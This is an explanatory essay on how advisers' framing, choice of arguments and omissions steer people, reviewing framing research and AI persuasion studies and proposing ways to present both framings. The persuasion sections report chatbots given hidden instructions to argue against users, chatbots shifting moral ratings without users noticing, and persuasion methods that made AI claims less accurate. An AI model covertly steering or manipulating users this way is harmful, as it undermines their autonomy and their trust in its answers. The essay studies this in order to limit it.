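# Presenting alternative framings and the strongest counterarguments to limit an adviser's influence

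## How an adviser's wording and choice of arguments steer people

An adviser is a person or AI system that informs, recommends or argues while someone else decides. Doctors, lawyers and chatbots all influence the decision, whether they mean to or not, because they have to choose their words and leave most things out. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on how language affects judgment, treats such choices as an unavoidable part of communication. Two honest advisers with the same facts can therefore lead the same person to different conclusions.

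Three safeguards might reduce this influence. The adviser can frame the same choice in a second way. It can present the strongest argument against the view it favors, often called a steelman, in a form that people who hold the opposing view would accept as their own. It can also disclose which considerations, options or evidence its advice left out. But the same adviser picks the second framing, writes the counterargument and decides which omissions to mention, so each safeguard may make people's conclusions depend less on the adviser, or may just push them in a new direction.

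### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave the standard demonstration of how much wording alone can do. They asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease, with an expected toll of 600 deaths, and to choose between two programs. One group of 152 read this version:

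- Program A saves 200 people. (72 percent chose it.)
- Program B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. (28 percent)

Another group, of 155, read this one:

- Under Program C, 400 people die. (22 percent)
- Under Program D, there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that 600 people die. (78 percent)

If 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die, so programs A and C are the same, as are B and D. The frame gap is the difference in choices between people who read one wording and people who read the other. Here, 72% chose A and 22% chose C, so the gap is 50 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

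They explain it with prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from some neutral point, and each further life adds less than the one before. Write v for the value a person attaches to an outcome. "Saves 200" makes the neutral point 600 deaths, so the outcomes are gains, and saving 200 is worth more than a third of saving 600: v(200) > ⅓ v(600). The certain program wins. "400 die" makes the neutral point no deaths at all. The outcomes are now losses, and 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600: v(−400) < ⅔ v(−600). Now the gamble wins. (The full theory also replaces the stated probabilities with decision weights.)

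Each student saw only one version, so the number who would have switched under the other wording cannot be calculated from the gap. If the two groups were alike, at least 50 percent would have switched. The share could be as high as 94 percent, if nobody preferred the certain program under both wordings.

Tversky and Kahneman observe that people would want their preferences not to depend on the wording, but are normally unaware that another wording exists. An adviser can show them the other wording, but this may not settle their choice. People who notice that their preferences conflict are often unsure how to resolve the conflict, and in the disease problem it is not obvious which of the two preferences they should give up.

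### Same facts, or different considerations

The disease problem is a case of equivalency framing, which presents the same facts in different but logically equivalent words. Much of what advisers do is emphasis framing, which means stressing one true consideration over others. Flusberg and colleagues mention the American dispute over businesses that turn away same-sex couples. One side presents it as a question of serving everyone equally and the other as a question of religious liberty, and these two descriptions are not logically equivalent.

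A frame gap is harder to interpret in the second case. Someone who picks A in one version of the disease problem and D in the other is inconsistent if the two wordings carry the same information, which some psychologists dispute. But someone who changes their mind about the business after hearing about religious liberty may only have remembered something relevant. Flusberg and colleagues lean toward this charitable reading of framing effects in general, which they see as sensible responses to messages that communicate different things. This reading justifies the listener's response more than the advice, because a person can respond sensibly to the one consideration they heard and still reach a conclusion they would drop on hearing the other. Leaving a consideration out is the most extreme form of emphasis.

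### Moral judgments

Framing affects moral judgments, not only choices that people care little about. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. People judged a moral scenario described either positively (lives saved, for example) or negatively (lives lost), with the same expected outcome in both versions. Among experiments that gave each version to a different group, the average effect was d = 0.50, meaning that the groups' average judgments differed by half a standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, a random person from the group with the higher average would score above a random person from the other group about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if framing had no effect.

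Experiments that showed both versions to the same people gave d = 0.67. This is not comparable with the 0.50, because the 0.67 comes from dividing by the spread of each person's change between versions, and the 0.50 from dividing by the spread of answers across people. So the higher figure doesn't show that seeing both versions strengthens the effect of wording.

Both numbers are probably too high. Small studies with weak effects were largely missing from the published record, and suspiciously many results fell right at the conventional threshold for statistical significance. McDonald and colleagues estimated the missing studies' results, added 93 of them, and got d = 0.22 for the separate-groups experiments, or about 56 percent on the same comparison. This method is rough because it infers the unpublished studies from the lopsidedness of the published ones. Still, 0.22 is the safer figure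 for judging how much a second wording could accomplish.

The range of scenarios is also narrow. Of the 243 effect sizes that McDonald and colleagues sorted by scenario, 207 came from the disease problem or a modified version of it. Scenarios with no lives at stake showed a similar effect (0.43 against 0.51, not a statistically significant difference), but there were only 25 of those. The evidence that wording affects moral judgment is solid for choices between a certain and a risky rescue, but much weaker for the questions about loyalty, honesty or family duty that people are more likely to bring to an adviser.

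### How far AI advisers move people

A framing experiment changes a sentence or two, while an AI adviser in conversation also chooses the arguments and answers objections as they come up. To measure how much this adds, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and gave some people a 200-word persuasive message to read instead. Conversation moved opinions 41 percent more than the static text with GPT-4o and 52 percent more with GPT-4.5. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

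*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June, compared AI systems with 56 elite competitive debaters, each at least a semifinalist in a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight paid hours to research them. The debaters moved people 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved people 4.6 points more. In a separate test, the AI raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

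The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had since been coached, and its fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The restriction reduced words, speed and claims together, so its result can't be attributed to the claims alone. But across conditions, the number of claims correlated closely with persuasion, and inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones. Most of the effect faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points after a median of ten months.

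All of these people had agreed to a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in something closer to ordinary use. They built a general-purpose chatbot, gave people four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to groups. One group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's position on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no version of the question. The open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

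Part of the reason is that the covert chatbot had few chances to argue about basic income. Four in ten people in its group never encountered such an argument, and those who did typically read a few sentences in a conversation about something else. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the unmodified one and were less willing to keep using it.

This is reassuring about stray remarks but much less so about advice, because someone who brings a question to an adviser has already invited a response. A side experiment by Velez and colleagues is closer to that situation. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a favorable picture and others a balanced one. The favorable version shifted views by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later.

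Smaller studies have found similar effects on moral questions. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale, then discuss some of them with a chatbot. They instructed the chatbot to argue for leniency if the person's rating was above five and for strictness if it was below five. Among people who met both kinds of argument, the low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and the high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and both shifts remained two weeks later. Extreme ratings tend to drift toward the middle even without persuasion, and the comparison scenarios could show little of this drift because their ratings averaged about 5.4. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this explanation. Participants found the persuasive chatbot and a neutral one equally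 likable and convincing, which is indirect evidence that they did not notice the influence.

Advice does not seem to need good arguments to influence people. In an experiment by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), reported in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, people followed moral advice as readily without reasons as with them, whether they thought it came from a chatbot or a moral adviser. The researchers suspect that advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma. If so, a safeguard that supplies better reasons may do less than its designers hope, because the people it should protect were not weighing reasons.

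A change in opinion does not always change behavior. The 2026 study *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* found that neither human nor AI advice changed people's prosocial decisions when real incentives were involved.

### Advisers for long moral reflection

The stakes are highest where people would use an adviser to work out what to value. *For A Deep Reflection* opens with a passage from *The Precipice* in which the philosopher Toby Ord imagines humanity reaching safety from existential risk and then taking its time to consider which future it wants, a process he calls the Long Reflection. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes another philosopher, William MacAskill, who hopes that if there is a correct moral view, very well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge on it.

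Lukas Gloor's essay *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* imagines one person in a quiet place with a superintelligent AI adviser that knows the schools of philosophy and has instructions to advise without favoring any values. Gloor doubts that the adviser could be fully neutral. Nobody can do philosophy without some method, so the adviser must already have one, and it will have leeway in how it reasons and words things. The order in which the person meets new considerations may also change what they conclude.

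Anyone can use subtraction to check that the programs in the disease problem match, but there is no similar check for a conclusion about what to value. A small early influence can also determine which questions the person thinks to ask next. This is a problem for MacAskill's hope too, because if many people reflect with the help of the same adviser and then agree, their agreement may be evidence of the adviser's influence rather than evidence about morality.

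Koralus (2025) argues in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* that people who face complex decisions alone risk being overwhelmed, but those who rely on AI systems risk losing autonomy to whoever controls how the choices are presented.

### The adviser gap

Judging a safeguard requires a measure of influence that covers an adviser's wording, arguments and omissions. Suppose one group of people consults an adviser that leans toward some position, and a similar group consults an adviser that leans against it. The adviser gap is the first group's average final view minus the second group's. If the adviser's lean made no difference, the gap would be zero.

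Most persuasion experiments instead measure the difference between people who met a persuader and people who did not. The adviser gap is the sum of two such differences, one in each direction. If arguments for a policy and arguments against it each move people 10 points from where they would otherwise be, the adviser gap is 20 points.

It is easy to mistake moderation for independence here. Take a policy that people with no adviser support at 70 on a 100-point scale, and two imaginary safeguards:

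| | Adviser leans for | Adviser leans against | Average | Adviser gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 80 | 60 | 70 | 20 |
| Safeguard X | 60 | 40 | 50 | 20 |
| Safeguard Y | 72 | 68 | 70 | 4 |

Safeguard X adds a push that brings the average to the exact middle of the scale, but people's views still depend on which adviser they had as much as before. Under safeguard Y, people still clearly support the policy, but it hardly matters which adviser they had. The same reasoning applies to the frame gap. If showing students both versions of the disease problem led 72 percent to choose the certain program whichever version they read first, the frame gap would be zero, even though 72 percent would be no closer to an even split than before.

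An adviser can influence people by making their views more moderate. The chatbot that Teng and colleagues used argued toward the midpoint of the scale whenever a rating lay above or below it, and its influence made those ratings more moderate on average. Counterarguments can also influence people. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), about a third of participants reversed their judgment of a moral dilemma after reading an AI-written argument against that judgment. The share was 32 percent when the question was whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and 37 percent when it was whether to push someone off a footbridge to stop the trolley. These reversals show that the counterarguments persuaded people, but they cannot show whether those people now depend less on the adviser, since the adviser wrote the counterarguments.

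A small gap between the two groups' choices can also mislead. Two advisers with opposite leanings may both leave out the same option, and their clients will then agree because of that omission. A third group with no adviser can help reveal an influence that both advisers share.

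## Deciding which advice needs a second wording or an opposing argument

An adviser that reworded every sentence and argued against every claim would be exhausting to use, and would mislead people on some questions. So a designer first has to decide where to use these safeguards. Whether advice needs a second wording depends on what information the first one carries, while the need for an opposing argument depends on the kind of question the person asked.

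### When a wording carries information

The case for a second wording seems simple if framing effects are errors. Decision researchers widely regard them as errors because they violate description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions of the same options should lead to the same choices. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) argues that this principle rests on two hidden assumptions, that a rational person must be able to rank every pair of options and that the wording carries no information relevant to the choice. It argues that both assumptions often fail.

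"Half full" and "half empty" are logically equivalent descriptions of a cup, but speakers are more likely to call it half empty if it used to be full, and listeners pick up on this. In an experiment by Sher and McKenzie, people sat in front of a full cup and an empty one and poured water from one into the other. Some then had to put "a half-empty cup" on the edge of the table, and others "a half-full cup". Those asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one that had started out full.

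Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage. A wording can reveal the speaker's point of comparison, as with the cup, or the speaker's opinion. When they asked people to describe a research team's record to a manager, those who had read about an impressive team were more likely to give the number of successes than those who had read about a weak one. So a manager who is told that 30 of 50 projects succeeded, rather than that 20 failed, can reasonably guess that the speaker thinks well of the team.

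Guesses like this can produce a framing effect by themselves. McKenzie and colleagues describe 2017 experiments in which Leong and colleagues asked one group to value a basketball player who either "made 40% of shots" or "missed 60% of shots". People who read "made" gave higher valuations. A second group guessed how a typical player performs, and guessed lower after reading "made". A third group read both numbers for the player, together with one person's guess from the second group. They valued the player more highly when the guess came from someone who had read "made". People who knew a lot about basketball, and so had less need to guess, showed a much smaller effect, but they were as sensitive as anyone else to the wording of a medical question.

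This explains why listeners respond to an adviser's wording, but it doesn't mean they can trust it. An AI adviser might say "85 percent survive" out of habit, or because its developer likes an upbeat style, even though the usual treatment saves 90 percent. A patient who infers that the new treatment is better than usual has reasoned sensibly but is wrong. The example of the basketball experts suggests that advisers can prevent this by supplying the comparison, so that nobody has to guess it.

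Some people want their doctor's wording to influence them. McKenzie and colleagues asked participants about a patient whose doctor could say either that a treatment cures 80 percent of patients or that 20 percent remain sick. Just over half thought it would be in the patient's interest to let the wording influence the decision, and reading arguments for or against this made no significant difference. This is evidence against Tversky and Kahneman's view that people want their preferences not to depend on wording. Nielsen and Rehbeck, however, took a different approach and got rather different results.

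### Whether the disease problem involves an error

Information leakage does not obviously explain the disease problem, because the certain and risky programs are either both described as gains or both described as losses. As far as McKenzie and colleagues know, nobody has shown why a speaker's choice of gain wording would be a reason to prefer the certain program.

The psychologist David Mandel has a different explanation. In ordinary speech, "200 people will be saved" often means that at least 200 will be. Program A then does at least as well as program B, which saves 200 people on average. In the other version, "400 people will die" means that at least 400 will, so program C does no better than program D, which averages 400 deaths. Someone who reads the numbers this way can pick A in one version and D in the other without being inconsistent.

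But people show similar shifts with sums of money, and McKenzie and colleagues find it implausible that anyone reads a sure gain of money as a minimum. In 2013, the psychologists Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson tested Mandel's reading more directly by adding the word "exactly" to the disease problem, and the frame gap persisted. Anton Kühberger, however, removed the effect in an experiment by completing the description of the certain option. Mandel's reading may therefore account for some of the effect in some versions of the problem, but it does not excuse the effect in general.

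The other hidden assumption was that people can rank every pair of options. Suppose someone comparing jobs thinks a point of interest is worth between two and three points of pay. For this person, a job that scores 5 for interest and 5 for pay is better than one that scores 4 and 6. But their values don't determine whether it is better than a job that scores 4 and 7.5, because the extra 2.5 points of pay may or may not make up for the lost point of interest. If the wording leads them to pick one of these two jobs over the other, they haven't made an error, whichever they pick.

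Values can also conflict. McKenzie and colleagues use Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student torn between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying home to support his mother. The student accepts both duties and has no principle for ranking them. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that a rational person in this position can describe the choice from each point of view and think critically about where the descriptions agree and differ. If the conflict remains, it may be rational to lean toward fighting under one description and toward staying under the other.

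Bermúdez does not use this argument to explain simple cases like the disease problem. The argument depends on the person comparing both descriptions, so it is also a good argument for supplying the second frame.

A person can depend on an adviser even when neither of them reasons badly. If the person's values leave a choice open and the adviser's wording decides it, the adviser has in effect made the choice, and the adviser gap would be large.

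Choices that look fine separately can also combine badly. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 percent chance of winning $1,000, and between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. Seventy-three percent took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Together, these choices give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that such combinations are common outside the laboratory. But someone who works through dozens of related moral questions with one adviser might be more exposed to them than most people.

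### Neutralize the wording or state the judgment

A designer can sort wordings by what a listener would infer from them. When the inference is true and useful, the adviser should state it explicitly: "85 percent survive five years, compared with 80 percent on the usual treatment, so I think this one is better." When the inference would be false, or the adviser had no comparison in mind, it should give both halves of the figure by saying that of 100 patients, 85 survive five years and 15 die.

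When a doctor has an opinion about a treatment, describing the treatment in both framings tells the patient less about that opinion than a franker choice of words would have. Doctors should therefore not use neutral wording to hide a recommendation.

Some words express a value and may have no neutral substitute. "Putting a parent in a home" and "arranging full-time care" can describe the same choice, but each phrase implies a judgment. In such cases, the adviser can say which value its wording reflects and then describe the choice from the other side. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave, Askell and Carlsmith suggest treating it as a warning sign of manipulation if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. An adviser passes this test if it can add, "I put it this way because I think your own health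 matters here too."

### When an opposing argument misleads

An opposing argument can do harm when the evidence is lopsided. False balance means presenting two sides as if they had similar support when they do not. The psychologist Derek Koehler tested its effects in experiments published in 2016. Participants saw how many members of an expert panel took each side of an issue, and some also read comments from two experts who disagreed. Those who read the comments distinguished less clearly between issues on which the panel largely agreed and issues on which it was split. They were also less likely to think the experts agreed enough to guide government policy, even when agreement was strong.

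Participants in Koehler's experiments could see the full count of expert opinions the whole time, so an adviser cannot assume that adding "most experts reject this" makes a steelman harmless. But the experiments quoted one expert on each side, so they don't show whether a brief objection followed by an answer would distort people's impressions as much.

An adviser should probably treat three kinds of question differently. On a settled fact, such as whether human activity is warming the climate, it should give the answer and say how strong the agreement is. If the user has already heard an objection, it can explain why the objection fails. On a disputed fact, such as how many jobs a particular rise in the minimum wage would eliminate, it should present the competing estimates and give more attention to the better-supported ones. On a disputed value, such as how much people today should sacrifice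 for people in the future, it should give the strongest argument against whatever view it favors.

Many questions mix settled and disputed matters. Whether to support a carbon tax, for example, depends on a settled fact, several disputed ones and at least one disputed value. An opposing argument about the value is useful to the person asking, but reopening the settled fact is not.

Moral questions are harder to sort, because people may disagree about whether a question is settled. For example, a parent might ask whether it is wrong to smack a child. Sweden banned the practice in 1979, and many people there would find it strange to treat the question as open. American parents may still legally do it, and many defend it. The dispute is partly factual, because studies link physical punishment to later behavior problems but researchers disagree about how much of the link is causal. Even if everyone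 agreed about the effects, a parent's authority would still conflict with a child's claim not to be hit.

An adviser could use local opinion to decide which questions are open to debate, but then it would call smacking children plainly wrong in Stockholm and debatable in Dallas, and a few generations ago it would have called smacking debatable in Stockholm too. If it relied on its own judgment instead, it could remove any view from discussion by declaring the matter closed, which would be a strong form of influence that users would have trouble noticing.

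A more practical test is whether the opposing view still has defenders who know the main evidence and arguments. By this test, smacking is still an open question, unlike slavery. Almost any position has a few such defenders, so the adviser still has to judge how many are enough. Koehler's result doesn't apply directly to moral questions, because it concerns how far experts agree, and people don't accept a panel's vote as the answer to such a question.

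In doubtful moral cases it seems better to include the opposing argument, because people can't weigh it if the adviser leaves it out, and they can still reject it if it's bad. However, the counterargument may itself persuade people, as it did in the study of older adults. The adviser should therefore also say how it has classified the question, so that a user who thinks smacking is plainly wrong, or plainly fine, can challenge the classification.

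### What developers and governments require

OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec, the public rulebook for its models, on October 29, 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model may take a side when a user asks it to, but should otherwise approach questions objectively, and that it should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. Most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change.

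The new edition also covers considerations that the user has not raised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. When appropriate, the model "can surface these considerations and help the user reflect". According to the same passage, a model that privately decides what someone really wants is substituting its own judgment for theirs. An adviser may therefore volunteer an opposing consideration but is not required to. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so give little guidance on hard cases, which would include questions like the one about smacking.

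The February 2025 edition was more specific about one-sided advice. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, the edition barred the model from steering users by selectively emphasizing or omitting key perspectives. On climate policy, for example, the model was supposed to give both economic and environmental arguments. Mowshowitz considers the two editions similar in philosophy and practice.

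Anthropic's rules are closer to the three-way division above. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to lean toward balanced information on political questions and to choose neutral terms over politically loaded ones where possible. Claude should give the best case for most viewpoints "if asked to do so", and should try to represent multiple perspectives where "there is a lack of empirical or moral consensus". The rules don't specify whose consensus counts, so the answers given to the parents in Stockholm and Dallas would depend on how Claude interprets that condition. Businesses that build on Claude can generally change these defaults.

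Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets a standard for steelmanning a view, which is that the people who hold it should recognize and support Claude's description. Anthropic also published some of the character traits it had trained into its models, in a process it calls experimental. One of these, for topics that might involve biases, is that it is "not my place to push humans to challenge their perspectives". A model with this trait may write an excellent steelman on request and seldom volunteer one. That protects people from unwanted pressure, but those who most depend on an adviser may be the least likely to ask for the other side.

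An American executive order of July 2025 approaches the issue through government purchasing. It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful on factual questions, to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, and to be ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. This exception for visible judgments resembles the rule that an adviser should state a judgment openly instead of hiding it in the wording, but the order contains no duty to present an opposing view. Even a rule about neutrality can use a contested framing. The order's own example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, and many people would dispute that description.

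### How the user's wording steers the adviser

These rules concern the adviser's influence on the user, but the user's wording can also change the adviser's answer. *DEFRAME* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) studied this in tests of whether language models treat social groups fairly. It defines framing disparity as a model's bias on favorably worded prompts minus its bias on unfavorably worded ones. One example pairs the stereotype that men are more rational than women with the claim that women are more emotional than men.

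The main tests covered eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). One benchmark gives a model a short scenario about people from two groups, then asks a question that the scenario doesn't give enough information to answer, so the correct response is "unknown". Bias was on average twice as large when the question was negative. On questions about disability, the smallest Llama model scored −13.3 with positive questions and 28.1 with negative ones, where zero means no bias and a score above zero means that answers follow the stereotype. The framing disparity, which is the first score minus the second, is −41.4, but the average of the two is only 7.4, so a designer who looked only at the average would miss most of the problem.

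The direction of the effect varied. On a benchmark with free-form answers, positive wording produced more harmful responses, apparently because the models were worse at recognizing stereotypes in favorable descriptions. On yes-or-no decisions about people, one of Google's Gemma models favored non-binary people over men under positive wording and men over non-binary people under negative wording, by similar amounts. A designer therefore can't fix the problem by always rewriting questions in positive terms.

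Lim and colleagues then had the models consider the opposite wording, write themselves guidelines for a fair answer, and revise their first response. On the first benchmark, this cut the framing disparity by 92 percent and the bias score by 93 percent on average. Existing methods that only tell a model to be unbiased often lowered the average bias score without closing the gap between wordings.

These models are much smaller than the best systems people now consult, and the tests measured only stereotyping, which is one possible problem with advice. Some of the paired prompts are also not strictly equivalent, since a person can be both rational and emotional. The results are still a reason to check an adviser for the same weakness. Someone who already feels guilty will tend to ask a question that implies guilt, and an adviser that follows the wording will repeat that judgment as if it were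 an independent opinion. Answering the question under both wordings can expose this problem, but not a bias that is the same in both answers.

### A procedure and three questions

A designer could combine all this into a check that the adviser runs before it replies:

1. Reword the user's question as someone with the opposite leaning would ask it. If the answer changes, find out why, and tell the user if the conflict remains.
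2. Separate the settled facts, disputed facts and disputed values in the question.
3. Look at how the draft answer words its main facts and options. State any comparison or recommendation that the wording implies. If it implies something false, give both halves.
4. Add opposing arguments on the disputed parts only, and say which parts the answer treats as settled if people contest that.

Suppose a parent asks, "Will the measles vaccine give my son autism?" Large studies have found no link, and the question is settled. The adviser says no, explains the evidence and offers no case for the other side. A parent who asks instead whether the vaccine is free of that risk should get the same conclusion. If the adviser mentions how often children get a fever after the shot, it also says how often they don't, and compares the risk with that of measles itself.

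A patient asks, "My surgeon says 90 percent of people survive this operation. Should I have it?" The adviser restates the figure as 90 survivors and 10 deaths in every 100 operations, then looks for how long similar patients live without surgery. The surgeon may have used the positive wording to imply a recommendation, and the patient can ask the surgeon directly. If specialists disagree about the long-term benefit, the adviser gives the competing estimates. How much risk is worth taking for a more active life depends on the patient's values. If the adviser recommends surgery, it should also make the best case for declining.

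The last person asks, "Am I wrong to put my father in a care home?" A sibling might have asked whether it is reasonable to arrange full-time care for him, and an adviser that reassures the sibling but not this person is only responding to the tone of the question. The answer depends partly on facts about the father's medical needs, the quality of the home and how caring for him is affecting the family, and partly on what children owe their parents, which people dispute. An adviser that thinks the move is justified should say so, then make the case against it in terms that someone who kept a parent at home would accept. It should also ask what the father wants, which is missing from both versions of the question.

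## Showing the gain and loss versions of one choice together

The simplest way to present both framings is to give both halves of a figure, such as "90 percent survive and 10 percent die". Gigerenzer (2014), in *Should patients listen to how doctors frame messages?*, suggests this to doctors who want to avoid hinting at a recommendation. He also uses it to answer the common view that every expert has to choose a frame.

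The gain and loss wordings appear in one message, so people can compare them before they form a view. Showing one wording after the other has failed to protect even professional philosophers from framing effects. But a message that contains both wordings can still favor one option through the way it is written.

### How to write the combined version

1. Find the reference point. Work out what each wording counts from, and what will happen if the person does nothing.
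2. Write both outcomes for every option. If 90 of 100 patients survive one treatment, say that 10 die, and do the same for the alternative.
3. Match the descriptions. Use the same verbs, the same points in time and the same order for every option.
4. Keep the same base number. Count everything out of the original 100 patients, without switching to "10 of the 50 survivors" halfway through.

The third step matters because mismatched descriptions can affect people's choices more than gain or loss wording does. In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026), 1,697 American adults chose between certain and risky options in scenarios about a disease, a drought, a wildfire and an investment. Different groups read different descriptions of the same options.

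Two of the gain versions, given here with the numbers from the original disease problem, show the difficulty. One group read only the good side of the certain option (200 people are saved) and only the bad side of the risky one (a two-thirds chance that nobody is saved), and took the risk 11 percent of the time. Another group read the opposite side of each option (400 people are not saved, or a one-third chance that all 600 are saved) and took the risk 62 percent of the time. Every statement is true, and both versions are worded in terms of saving people. Yet they differ by 51 percentage points, compared with 24 points between the standard gain and loss versions in the same experiment.

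### A medical choice

In 1982, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. In the mortality version, 10 of every 100 surgery patients die during treatment, 32 have died after one year, and 66 after five. No radiation patients die during treatment, but 23 of every 100 have died after one year and 78 after five. Treatment has changed since 1982, so these figures are only an example.

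The mortality version presents outcomes as losses from a starting point of 100 living patients. Neither it nor the survival version gives a figure for how long people live if they refuse both treatments. The adviser should find that figure or say that it is missing.

The next step is to add the survivors. Subtracting each number from 100 gives 90, 68 and 34 for surgery, and 100, 77 and 22 for radiation. To match the descriptions, the adviser reports the living first and the dead second for both treatments, at the same three moments. Every figure refers to the 100 patients who started treatment:

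| Of 100 patients | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| When treatment ends | 90 alive, 10 dead | 100 alive, 0 dead |
| After one year | 68 alive, 32 dead | 77 alive, 23 dead |
| After five years | 34 alive, 66 dead | 22 alive, 78 dead |

The patient can now see that surgery costs 10 lives at the start and leaves 12 more people alive after five years.

The numbers in each cell add up to 100, which should prevent a mistake that the original wording can cause. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, suspected that people read the deaths at each stage as separate groups, so that 10, 32 and 66 make 108 deaths among 100 patients. They gave 90 Italian students the original wordings. Of those who read about survival, 64 percent preferred surgery, compared with only 22 percent of those who read about deaths. Another 90 students read clearer versions, in which 10 patients die during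 treatment, 22 more by one year and 34 more by five years. With these versions, the shares were 73 and 71 percent.

In a further experiment with only the mortality wording, 52 percent of people who read the original version said its numbers were wrong, compared with about 11 percent for the clearer one. Much of the frame gap in these experiments therefore came from bad arithmetic rather than from gains and losses. Some gap may have remained, because with 45 students reading each version, Macchi and Zulato could easily have missed a difference of ten points.

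### A choice about a population

In DeKay's version of the disease problem, 3,000 people are at risk. Suppose all of them will die if nobody acts. An adviser tells a health minister that 1,800 people will die under program A. Under program B, there is a two-fifths chance that nobody dies and a three-fifths chance that everyone does.

The reference point is harder to find here than in the medical case, because "saved" and "die" imply different ones. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, remarks that there is nothing to gain in the disease problem, because lives can only be lost. Someone could reply that the disease has already arrived, so the 1,200 people a program rescues count as a gain. The adviser can avoid taking sides by stating both reference points: before the outbreak all 3,000 people were expected to live, and without a program all 3,000 will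 now die.

Writing both outcomes means adding the 1,200 survivors of program A, and the survivors in each branch of program B. To match the descriptions, the adviser uses "survive" and "die" throughout and avoids phrases such as "not saved", which turn out to cause trouble. The base number is 3,000 everywhere, and the chances are all out of five. The minister then reads:

- With no program, 0 people survive and 3,000 die.
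- With program A, 1,200 people survive and 1,800 die.
- With program B, there are 2 chances in 5 that 3,000 people survive and 0 die, and 3 chances in 5 that 0 people survive and 3,000 die.

This version also rules out Mandel's "at least" reading, because the survivors and the dead account for everyone.

### Where the combined version leaves people

People who read both wordings may not end up halfway between those who read only the gain version and those who read only the loss version. The difference between those two groups can be large. According to *Describing treatment effects to patients*, a review of 40 experiments, people preferred surgery to other treatments about one and a half times as often when they read survival figures as when they read mortality figures.

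In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, Peng, He and colleagues (2013) compared all three versions. They asked 404 first-year medical students in China to choose between surgery and radiation for cancer, either as the patient or as a doctor advising one. The students answered on a scale from 1 (confidently radiation) to 6 (confidently surgery).

In 2011, researchers in Geneva published a mail survey of 1,431 doctors and 1,121 recently hospitalized patients, who judged an imaginary trial of a new drug. Some read that 96 percent of patients survived on the new drug and 94 percent on the old one, some that 4 percent died on the new drug and 6 percent on the old one, and some that the new drug cut deaths by a third. Others read all three descriptions together.

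| | Survival wording | Combined | Mortality wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, students advising a patient (average score) | 3.41 | 3.03 | 2.16 |
| Peng and colleagues, students choosing for themselves (average score) | 2.64 | 2.56 | 2.28 |
| Geneva survey, doctors who rated the new drug more effective | 51.8% | 69.8% | 68.3% |
| Geneva survey, patients who rated the new drug more effective | 51.7% | 71.2% | 66.8% |

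Among the students who gave advice, the combined version produced results closer to those for the survival wording. In the Geneva survey, its results were close to those for the mortality wording and far from those for the survival wording.

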